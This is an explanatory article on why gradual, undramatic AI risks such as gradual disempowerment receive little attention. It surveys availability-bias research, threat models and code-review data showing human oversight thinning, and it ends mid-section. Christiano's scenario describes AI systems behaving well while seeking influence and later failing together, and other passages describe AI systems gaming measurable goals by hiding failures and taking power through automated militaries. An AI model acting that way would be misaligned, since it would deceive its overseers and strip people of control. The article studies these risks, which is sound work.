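# Neglect of AI risks that produce no memorable incidents

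## The claim that undramatic AI risks are neglected

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm within days or over several decades. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen and released it in an airport, the outbreak would have a date, a place and a death toll. Suppose instead that ministries, banks, courts and newsrooms hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time because the system is cheaper or does the job better. After thirty years, the country's citizens might have little influence over it, and nobody could say exactly when they lost it.

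The pathogen is a sudden risk, whose harm would arrive in a recognisable event. The harm from a diffuse risk, such as the slow handover, builds up through many small changes with no single event to mark it. Some researchers hold that AI safety work has concentrated on sudden risks and neglected diffuse ones. One explanation is that people remember and picture events, so they easily overlook dangers that don't produce any.

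*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar distinction within existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive. On the "decisive" hypothesis, superintelligent AI would cause this through an abrupt, large-scale event. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken the systems on which societies depend, until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually cause damage together.

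A diffuse risk, unlike an accumulative catastrophe, need not end in a visible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, while the economy might appear to thrive by the usual measures.

Some definitions leave little room for a catastrophe of this sort. In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) that Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. He describes an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history, the point at which humanity failed. A reader who adopts this definition may leave a slow loss of influence off a list of existential catastrophes because of the definition, not because the loss is hard to remember. The definition excludes less if the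 decisive moment can pass unnoticed. A slow process can reach lock-in, the point after which nobody can reverse it in practice, on a day when nothing newsworthy happens.

Kulveit and colleagues write that two scenarios have motivated most of the work on AI existential risk: deliberate misuse, and an abrupt power grab by AI systems whose goals differ from their makers'. They cite examples of such work but give no count. Kasirzadeh also treats the decisive view as the conventional one, but notes that more and more scholars write about existential risk without endorsing that view.

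Kasirzadeh suggests reasons unrelated to memory for the gap between research on existential risk and research on AI's social harms. Discussion of existential risk has historically revolved around models of an agent pursuing a goal, which suit a takeover story better than a slow social change. The best-known writers on existential risk also tend to share outlooks such as longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and some researchers on social harms find those outlooks problematic or irrelevant. A field can inherit its subject matter from such models and outlooks.

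### The neglect argument

The psychological version of the claim has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Diffuse risks yield few incidents, meaning harmful events or near misses that someone can date, describe and record.
2. People judge how large a risk is partly by the cases they remember.
3. Attention, including money, research time and legislation, follows judged risk.
4. Therefore diffuse risks get less attention than their expected harm warrants.

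Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In Kasirzadeh's example, if a language model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. Nobody can make this calculation with much confidence for the loss of human influence over a state or for an AI takeover.

The premises require different kinds of evidence. To test whether diffuse harms yield few incidents, researchers need a slow harm whose size is already known from official statistics, so they can check how much of it appears in news reports and incident databases. Without that independent measure, few recorded incidents could equally mean that little harm had occurred. Testing the premise about remembered cases requires experiments that compare memorable and forgettable causes of harm whose true frequencies are known.

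It is harder to show that people give a risk more attention because they judge it to be larger. This requires several years of data on the same risks, covering both how large people judge each risk to be and how much effort goes into it. Attention can also raise the judged risk, because a well-funded research field produces scenarios that make its risk easier to picture.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The premises would show that diffuse risks get less attention than they would if people remembered them better. Whether that is too little depends on the expected harm from diffuse risks and from sudden ones, and on what another dollar or hour of work on each would achieve.

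### Availability

The premise about remembered cases rests on a proposal in *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) that people often estimate a frequency or probability by how easily examples come to mind. Repetition strengthens an association in memory, and people who judge by availability take a strong association as a sign of many repetitions. This method usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency affects how easily examples come to mind.

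People can sense how hard it would be to retrieve examples without actually retrieving them. In one study, 42 participants were given sets of nine letters. For some sets they had seven seconds to guess how many words they could build in two minutes, and for others they built the words. Across sixteen sets, the average guess and the average number of words built correlated at 0.96.

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K, for example, are easier to recall than words with K in third place. Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that it was twice as common. A typical text actually contains about twice as many words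 with K in third place as words that begin with K. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

Neither an AI takeover nor the gradual loss of human influence has happened, so nobody can recall instances of either. The relevant part of Tversky and Kahneman's paper is therefore its last section, on events that seem unique. They suggest that people build a story leading from the present to such an event and judge the event likely if the story comes easily. People tend to keep these stories simple, varying only the most obvious factors and rarely considering how changes might interact. One compelling story can also stop people from thinking of others.

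If this is right, diffuse AI risks are at a disadvantage. A takeover story can consist of one machine, one plan and a few steps. In a story about humans gradually losing influence, employers, tax systems, voters and media all change at once and affect one another, and people seldom construct such stories. However, Tversky and Kahneman offered these remarks as speculation, and their ten studies all dealt with countable quantities.

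One of their examples also suggests that people don't simply pay more attention to sudden risks. They quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that managers on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. The managers struggled to imagine a disaster larger than any on record, even though it would have been very dramatic. An AI takeover is also outside anyone's experience. If it is easy to picture, that is presumably because of films and thought experiments, and other stories could in principle make a diffuse risk easy to picture too.

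### Judged causes of death

The classic test with real dangers came five years later. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) arranged 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease, into 106 pairs. They gave the pairs to 111 people recruited through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and to 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as among the best-informed citizens in town. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

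Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes. Only 42% of the students picked asthma as the deadlier, and on average they judged tornadoes almost three times as deadly (the average is a geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme guesses). Among the League members, 68% picked asthma, but on average they thought it only three and a half times as deadly. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only about 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked strokes.

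Lichtenstein and colleagues separated two errors in these answers. The first was that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This error shrinks the differences between causes but cannot by itself reverse their order, so it does not explain why the students ranked tornadoes above asthma. The second error varied by cause. Relative to the general trend, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods, homicide and cancer, and underestimated deaths from asthma, diabetes, stroke and tuberculosis. The researchers called the underestimated causes "quiet killers" and suggested availability and newspapers' heavy coverage of violent deaths as likely reasons.

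Warning people did not help. In one follow-up, 30 students read an explanation of how publicity and ease of imagining distort such estimates, were asked to guard against the distortion, and then judged 31 of the pairs. They did no better than 22 students who had read no such warning. In another, participants saw the earlier, mistaken answers and tried to improve on them. Those who had read about the sources of error came closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who had not.

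For decades textbooks cited the study as proof that people overestimate dramatic dangers. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the data, partly because the original study had never tested statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed. Pachur classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on remarks in the original paper, and checked the classification by having 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was. Pachur then compared each cause's rank in people's estimates with its true rank, in the 1978 data and in later studies that used the same causes.

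The 1978 data gave moderate evidence of an effect, being about eight times as probable under a model in which drama mattered as under one in which it did not. A German study from 2005 and a Swiss one from 2012 each favoured the model without the effect by a factor of between four and five. Pooling the three gave odds of about seven to one against an effect. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates, the evidence still leaned against an effect but was inconclusive, and one of the two pooled analyses showed a small bias towards dramatic causes. The evidence for a similar bias in media coverage, by contrast, remained strong.

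The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur concludes that people use remembered cases but discount those they know only from the media.

This weakens the neglect argument in its usual form. If headlines do not raise people's estimates of how often something happens, a shortage of headlines about diffuse AI risks may not lower them. Personal cases could even raise estimates of diffuse risks more than estimates of dramatic ones, because many people may come to know someone whose job or benefits depended on an AI system's decision, while nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover. But they would have to recognise the case as an instance of a larger risk, which is much easier with a death from asthma than with one of many automated decisions.

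Pachur's analysis uses ranks, so it misses errors that leave the order of the causes unchanged. It also covers only estimates of frequency, and Pachur allows that media coverage may still affect how worried people are and which subjects reach the public agenda.

### Shifting baselines

Availability affects how people judge from the cases they know. Gradual change can keep them from noticing a case at all, because their idea of what is normal shifts as the change goes on. Ecologists had described this effect with declining wildlife, and *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast it happens with the weather.

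The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by users in the continental United States from between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those that mentioned the weather. They used the average temperature in 1981–1990 for each county and week of the year as a fixed reference. Some places and seasons had since warmed a good deal and others had cooled, so they could compare how much people remarked on the same departure from the reference when it was new to them and when they had lived with it for years.

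People posted more about unusual temperatures, especially unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks. After about five years in a row of unusually cold weeks, they no longer posted more about the cold. The effect faded faster for hot weeks, though those estimates were less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

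To check whether people had stopped remarking on the temperatures because they had learned to live with them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts gloomier even after five to ten years of exposure, so people still felt worse in conditions they no longer remarked on.

The baseline is a weighted average of past temperatures. For a given place and week of the year, with T(y) as the temperature in year y, it is

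B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8),

where the weights w add up to one. Suppose the temperature rises by a steady 0.05 °C a year. The baseline rises at the same rate a few years behind, so the gap between the two is 0.05 °C times the average lag in years. The lag lies somewhere between two and eight years, which keeps the gap between 0.1 and 0.4 °C for as long as the trend lasts, while a century of it adds up to 5 °C. Moore and colleagues found much the same in climate projections for a future of high emissions: against the moving baseline, the average year came out only slightly warm, and 26% of years came out cooler than expected.

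In this model, people notice how fast something changes but not how much it has changed in total. That makes it less clear how far the result applies to AI, even if people form expectations about institutions as they do about weather, which Moore and colleagues did not study. If AI systems take over a line of work within two or three years, people whose expectations lag by several years would still notice the change. They are more likely to miss it when an agency drops one human check a year for twenty years. Moore and colleagues also caution that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires in this way, which fits the idea that sudden harms continue to attract attention.

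### Salience, judged probability and effort

Saying that people neglect a risk can mean that it has low salience (it seldom stands out or comes up), that they judge it improbable, or that they put little effort into addressing it. In the evidence above, counts of posts about the weather measure salience, and questions about whether asthma or tornadoes kill more people measure judged frequency. None of these experiments measured spending, research or legislation, so they don't directly support the premise that attention, in the sense of effort, follows judged risk.

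A risk can be salient without people judging it more probable. In Pachur's analysis, dramatic deaths dominate the media without clearly inflating people's estimates. Moore and colleagues did find a link between salience and judged probability in a simple first test. Belief in climate change was related to how warm a county's recent weather had been relative to the moving baseline, even after they controlled for the county's total warming since the 1980s. They regard the result as preliminary, and it covers only belief, not support for any policy.

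Salience might also affect effort directly. Moore and colleagues draw on political science research that holds that policy tends to advance in short windows when a problem has the public's attention. A legislature could therefore act on a sudden AI risk after an alarming incident but never address a diffuse one that its members consider just as probable. This version of the neglect argument would hold even if remembered cases didn't affect anyone's estimate of the odds.

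Low effort can have other causes too. Kulveit and colleagues, who take gradual disempowerment very seriously, stress that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. A funder who shared their estimate of the danger and thought about it every day might still spend little on it because there was no promising project to fund. More vivid examples would not lead that funder to spend more, but a workable proposal might.

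## Gradual disempowerment and why it produces no incident

Gradual disempowerment is probably the diffuse AI risk that researchers have worked out in the most detail. Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why governments, companies and media serve people as well as they do now.

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example through voting and consumer choice. The conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that institutions also serve people because they need people to function. A company has to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept, and a government would ruin itself by ruining its taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

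AI could remove institutions' dependence on people's work. If AI systems do a job better or more cheaply, organisations that insist on human staff lose business to those that don't, so even managers who would rather keep people end up replacing them. Once an institution can do without people's work, people can no longer pressure it by threatening to stop, and it has less reason to give them what they want. Institutions also reward some things that people don't want, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

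None of this requires AI systems to disobey anyone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, used online video as an example in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. Viewers may regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its makers know what they are making, but anyone who makes long educational videos instead gets fewer views. Giving every producer a perfectly obedient AI would not change that. In an essay for *The Guardian Weekly*, *Will AI make us obsolete?* (2025), Duvenaud writes that humans could lose control without any plot by the machines, just because AI and robotics kept improving. The argument depends on that improvement, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

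### The economy

People influence the economy by working, spending and owning things, and most people rely on wages to spend and own. Economists often object that automation has always left more work to do. Even people who are worse than a machine at everything can, in theory, earn something by doing what they are least bad at. Duvenaud accepted this in the 80,000 Hours interview but argued that hiring someone costs more than the wage, because people are unreliable and take effort to manage. Companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds, for example, even for a dollar an hour. Once AI surgeons are clearly safer than human ones, a hospital that lets a human operate will look reckless. The change may come in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone.

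People could lose their wages and still grow rich, since AI profits go to humans as long as humans own the AI. Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect people for long. When the Industrial Revolution began, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He admits that he can't explain conclusively how human owners would lose out, and that they might keep collecting a small share forever. He also expects the early years to be good for the average person, because almost everything would get cheaper.

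### The state

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said in the same interview. He cited the political scientist Allan Dafoe's explanation of why Prussia started educating its population in the eighteenth century. Armies with muskets were beating knights and badly armed peasants, and musketeers needed some schooling. The Prussian elite disliked the idea but had to compete. If this explanation is right, competition could also lead states to stop investing in their people once machines do both the fighting and the work.

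Oil states are a partial comparison, because their governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states lose the incentive to look after their people, and that a state living on taxes from AI would lose it too. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty, which does not fit Saudi Arabia or Oman. Duvenaud's comparison is more careful. He said that oil money in Saudi Arabia pays for comfortable make-work jobs, but the people who hold them have little room to disagree with the ruler. Norway also grew rich on oil, but it had a strong democratic government that could commit to sharing the money.

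Duvenaud also expects politics to get harsher when most people live on a state benefit. They couldn't become better off by producing more, so they would have to persuade the government to pay their group more, often at another group's expense. With plenty of free time, many would become full-time activists. A government that faced constant protests would be tempted to restrict them, and would no longer need people to move around freely to keep the economy going. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force leaders into this while citizens still had wealth and could organise. Duvenaud replied that countries might avoid the race if they saw it coming and coordinated early enough.

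### Culture

Until recently, ideas, stories and customs could spread only through human minds, and groups whose customs did them serious harm tended to die out or change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens culture's dependence on people by producing culture and choosing what people see. Duvenaud adds that people will spend much of their time talking to machines, and machines will increasingly talk to one another, so ideas that few humans would endorse could spread.

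His early example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI tried to retire when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users who had formed close relationships with the model protested, and the company kept it available. Neither side had planned this, yet people ended up demanding that a company spend resources to keep an AI system running. Duvenaud conceded in the interview that this was not itself disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted.

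The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that producers will keep making what humans like as long as humans have money to spend. Duvenaud agreed that such a market might survive but thought it would be tiny compared with the exchanges between machines. On this view, the cultural part of the argument depends heavily on the economic part.

### How losses in one area speed up losses in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three losses reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A government that depends on those companies for revenue has reason to write rules that favour AI over human staff. People who work and socialise with AI systems all day may then be more willing to vote for such rules. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of this loop, because culture is where people form the values they bring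 to politics. It argues that a distorted culture leads to bad politics and then to bad regulation of the economy, which speeds up the adoption of AI and so distorts culture further.

The loop also weakens the usual remedies. People who suffer from a market failure can ask the government to step in, and they can use the press and elections against a bad government. Neither remedy works well if people lose influence over all three at once.

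How much this matters depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose people lose one unit of influence over the economy, and the effects on the state and culture cost them another *g* units in the economy. The same thing then happens again, so the total loss is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If *g* is 0.5, the total comes to 2, so the loss levels off at twice its original size. If *g* is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links in words and don't estimate their strength, so a runaway loss is possible but they haven't demonstrated it. Other effects work against the loop. Unemployed voters may demand limits on AI, and Duvenaud's main hope is that good AI advice will help people see the danger and coordinate against it. He says it is not at all clear which side would win.

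### An earlier account

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that unless progress is very fast, an AI catastrophe probably won't consist of a malicious system taking its creators by surprise. His first scenario, "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should. A police force that pursued measurable goals would reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People would correct such measures for a while, until the system became too complex for them to follow.

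Christiano expected well-informed people to disagree about whether this was going badly, since they would be getting richer for some time. He thought there might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In Christiano's second scenario, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that helps them get it. During a war or another crisis they fail together, and humans can't recover. People would remember this event, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. Christiano also warned that a society might not respond until it had a clear warning shot, and that a society good at fixing small failures might never have a medium-sized one.

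Both scenarios describe what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if researchers succeed. They attribute this loss to institutions no longer needing people, whereas Christiano attributes it to AI systems pursuing the wrong measures. The two causes could combine, for example in a finance ministry whose AI systems maximise tax revenue.

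Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, complained in a comment under Christiano's post that such descriptions mislead readers into thinking no robot armies are involved. If every effective army is automated, whoever or whatever controls the machines can override human objections by force. A slow scenario may therefore sound undramatic partly because its description omits the automated armies.

### A tax base that changes over ten years

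Suppose a democratic country raises €100 billion a year in taxes, €60 billion of it from wages. Over ten years AI takes over much of the paid work, and the government taxes the profits that AI companies make there. These figures are invented, in billions of euros a year:

| Year | Taxes on wages | Taxes on AI profits | Other taxes | Total | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 | 38 | 100 | 60% |
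| 3 | 50 | 14 | 40 | 104 | 48% |
| 6 | 36 | 37 | 42 | 115 | 31% |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 135 | 15% |

In the first two years, thousands of managers separately decide not to replace staff who leave. An insurer's claims department shrinks from 400 people to 250 without dismissing anyone, and customers get their money in two days instead of three weeks. Each manager can point to a competitor that has already done the same. A business reporter could write about the faster payments or a weak quarter for hiring.

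By the third year, revenue from wage taxes has fallen by €10 billion. The finance minister proposes a higher tax on AI profits, and parliament passes it easily because the alternatives are to cut pensions or tax the remaining workers more. Newspapers report the new tax on their front pages as a defeat for the technology companies. A year later, parliament spends some of the money on a monthly payment to adults without work. Reporters interview families and accurately report that they would have lost their homes without it.

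In the sixth year, the budget committee has to choose between a retraining programme and power lines for data centres. At the start of the decade, a 1% rise in wages would have added €600 million a year in tax revenue, and a 1% rise in AI profits only €20 million. The figures are now €360 million and €370 million. Officials calculate that the power lines will raise profits by more than the programme would raise wages, so the committee chooses the power lines and promises the proceeds to hospitals. A local reporter might cover the closure of a training college where enrolment had already been falling.

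Four companies of similar size now pay nearly all of the tax on AI. In the eighth year, one of them threatens to move its operations abroad unless it can build faster. Ministers agree to shorten the time residents have to object to a new data centre from a year to six weeks, because losing the company would mean cutting the monthly payment. The change might get a short news article quoting an angry resident.

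In the tenth year the budget is tight, so the government trims the payment, and the unions call a general strike. A week without any paid work would have cost the treasury about €1.2 billion in wage taxes when the decade began, but now costs about €0.4 billion. AI systems also keep most services running, so ministers wait for the strike to end. Reporters cover the strike widely, but as a dispute over a benefit. It fails because of decisions other people made over the previous nine years. Voters can replace the government at the next election, but its successor will depend on the same four companies, each of which pays almost as much tax as all the country's employees together.

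The government had good reason to tax AI profits, because it would otherwise have had only €65 billion in the tenth year. The token-tax paper proposes that governments pass such taxes before they lose all incentive to do so. The taxes would pay for benefits, but they would not make the treasury depend on citizens for revenue again. Voters could still demand that ministers refuse to give in to the company's threat to leave, and several countries could agree on a common tax rate so that the company gained nothing by leaving. People lose bargaining power in this example, but how much they lose depends on choices like these.

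### What keeps the change from becoming an incident

Plenty of newsworthy things happen in the example, including a strike, but nobody would record any of them as an incident of disempowerment.

The story has no culprit, because the managers, ministers and committee members all acted within their powers and could defend their reasons in public. An investigative reporter would find no wrongdoing to expose, and a resident who sued would have trouble naming a defendant.

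The loss has no date either, because the share of revenue from wages falls every year and no single year stands out. Even lock-in is hard to date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. They may not discover that those means are gone until they try to use them, as the unions did. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. Such a workforce could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement, and by then people would have no alternative to it.

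Most of the steps bring a visible benefit, such as customers getting paid sooner or families keeping their homes. These cases are easy to remember, so people who judge by availability might conclude that the change is going well. Duvenaud expects something similar in government, where politicians with AI advisers may at first represent their voters better.

The harm is visible only in totals. A family can notice a smaller monthly payment, but a change in the sources of tax revenue appears only when someone compares budgets from different years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could affect policy. In its scenario, set in about 2049, governments rush out emergency relief whenever an industry visibly collapses but do not address people's slower loss of economic importance.

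People also keep their formal rights to vote, sue and own property, so no law or court ruling marks the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared, and in the 2049 scenario elected representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. Duvenaud compares this to the British monarchy, which kept the throne while Parliament and other institutions gradually took over the important decisions.

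Because gradual disempowerment produces no incident, reporters who cover it have to report what researchers fear. CBS News did so in October 2026 in an article headlined "The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop", which opened with the latest digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarized the CBS article a day later. It quotes Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace, as saying that people feel powerless because stopping the process would take an effort by the whole of society.

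Gradual disempowerment could still end in an event that everyone would notice. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of power, such as a coup, once much of the military is automated. If so, people could do something about it only during the earlier period, when there are no incidents.

### What has happened so far

The argument rests partly on history. Governments have invested in their people when they needed those people, and some oil states have given their citizens little say. But Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it found oil, so its politics aren't evidence of what happens to a democracy that stops needing its workers. Norway is closer to that case and has remained democratic, although it still depends on its people for nearly everything except the oil.

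The evidence on culture is more recent and harder to interpret. Users persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, and Landymore reports that experts see signs of students letting AI tools replace their own thinking. *Memetic Capture* treats it as established that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

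The rest is projection. No country has yet lost most of its wage taxes to AI, and nobody has seen a government serve its people worse because AI made their work unnecessary. Duvenaud nevertheless puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. The summary defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values, so the figure covers other routes to disaster as well as gradual disempowerment.

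He also concedes that any particular scenario sounds a bit far-fetched, because a listener hears about one change without the others that would make it seem inevitable at the time. If Tversky and Kahneman are right about how people judge unique events, people will think the risk is less likely as a result.

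## Slow weakening of human oversight and shared knowledge

No state has yet stopped needing its citizens, but researchers can already look for two changes that would make that harder to prevent. People may be losing oversight, the ability to check, correct or refuse what AI systems do. Societies may also be slowly losing the ability to find out, agree on and use what is true, which is called epistemic degradation.

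Oversight can weaken while every formal check stays in place. A bank may require an employee to approve each loan that its AI system recommends. The approval is worth little if the employee must review 400 recommendations a day, has stopped reading them because they are always fine, or has forgotten how to assess a loan.

### More output than people can review

Software companies offer the best data on the weakening of human oversight, because many of them record every time one programmer checks another's work. A programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the change goes into the product.

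*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

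The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of developers who reviewed code grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length also rose from 35 lines to 61, so reading everything would have required each reviewer to read roughly three and a half times as many lines.

Instead, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, and it overtook the human share within months of the announcement. Multiplying the human shares by the growth in volume gives a rough picture of how much reviewing people did, for every 100 pull requests at the start:

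| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Person approved it without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People at this company reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A manager who counted only completed reviews would have thought oversight was growing.

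The product did not visibly get worse as human review thinned out. Programmers often undo a bad change with another pull request, called a revert, and the researchers found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. In the week or two after an AI-written change went in, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers take these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

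Perhaps the human reviews had never caught much, or the AI reviewers now caught the same things. Either way, the company lost little on ordinary days but became more exposed to faults that AI authors and AI reviewers both tend to miss. Reverts also show only the mistakes that someone notices quickly, not a security hole that nobody has found yet or a program that gets harder to understand every month. He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

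Human review of code has also declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code projects at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, but the rate for those with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Reviewers also commented less. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

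The two studies conflict on whether people neglect AI-written code in particular. At the company in He and colleagues' study, an AI-written change was as likely to get a human review as another change by the same author in the same month, and it drew about 9% more comments. But in both studies, people commented on a smaller share of all code. Some of this decline may be harmless, because AI tools can remove the small errors that reviewers used to point out.

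Developers have turned to AI for help with the extra reading. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found that 79% of respondents used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, while between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. The interviews suggest that rising volume leads people to adopt AI for reviewing, although the study can't establish cause and effect.

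A revert is the closest thing to an incident here, since it has a date, an author and a log entry. But reverts held steady while the share of changes that no person reviewed nearly tripled, so the company would have learned nothing about its reviews by counting reverts. It wouldn't have learned much more from one spectacular revert, because programmers also made bad changes when people reviewed nearly every change.

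### Approval as a routine

A person can approve something without really checking it. Throughout He and colleagues' study, the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviewing therefore consisted of silent approvals.

A sensible reviewer might approve changes made by AI tools without reading them carefully. If one change in 200 contains a serious fault and a careful reading takes half an hour, reviewers spend 100 hours for every fault they find. If the tools improve until only one change in 2,000 has a serious fault, they spend 1,000 hours. Colleagues waiting for a change notice the delay the same day, while a missed fault may go unnoticed for months. Reviewers therefore have the least reason to read carefully when the system is most reliable, and they may be badly prepared for a rare failure.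 He and colleagues cite research on automation for a related warning that people start to rely too much on machines when they can't keep up with what they supervise.

Attention can fade within a working day. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference poster, covers 1,700 procedures at the University of Montreal Hospital Center. With the software on, doctors found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of patients during their first three procedures of the day and in 39.9% during later ones. With it off, the rate stayed near 40% all day.

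This pattern would make sense if doctors grew tired of the alerts and began to ignore them. A change in the kinds of patients who come later in the day is a less likely explanation, because it should have changed the results without the software too. By late in the day, the AI no longer improved doctors' results, though it didn't make them worse. A hospital that looked only at the daily average would still have seen an improvement.

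Approvals without comments are harder to interpret, because the log looks the same whether the reviewer read the change closely and found nothing to say or only skimmed it. To find out whether reviewers are reading closely, a company would have to plant errors and see who caught them.

Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. That decision can probably be dated, but AI review had overtaken human review months earlier, and the company was mostly making official what its staff already did. If a silent approval had let a serious fault through, investigators would probably have asked why that particular reviewer missed it, and the answer would not have covered the thousands of equally quick approvals that did no harm.

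### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs to know what a mistake looks like. People learn this largely by doing the work, and they do less of it when AI does it for them. Some lost skills don't matter for oversight. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but now have GPS. Losing a skill matters more when people used it to judge whether what they saw was true.

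The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study at four Polish centres, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the centres introduced AI detection at the end of 2021 and from then on randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at procedures done without AI, to find out how well doctors performed on their own after getting used to the software.

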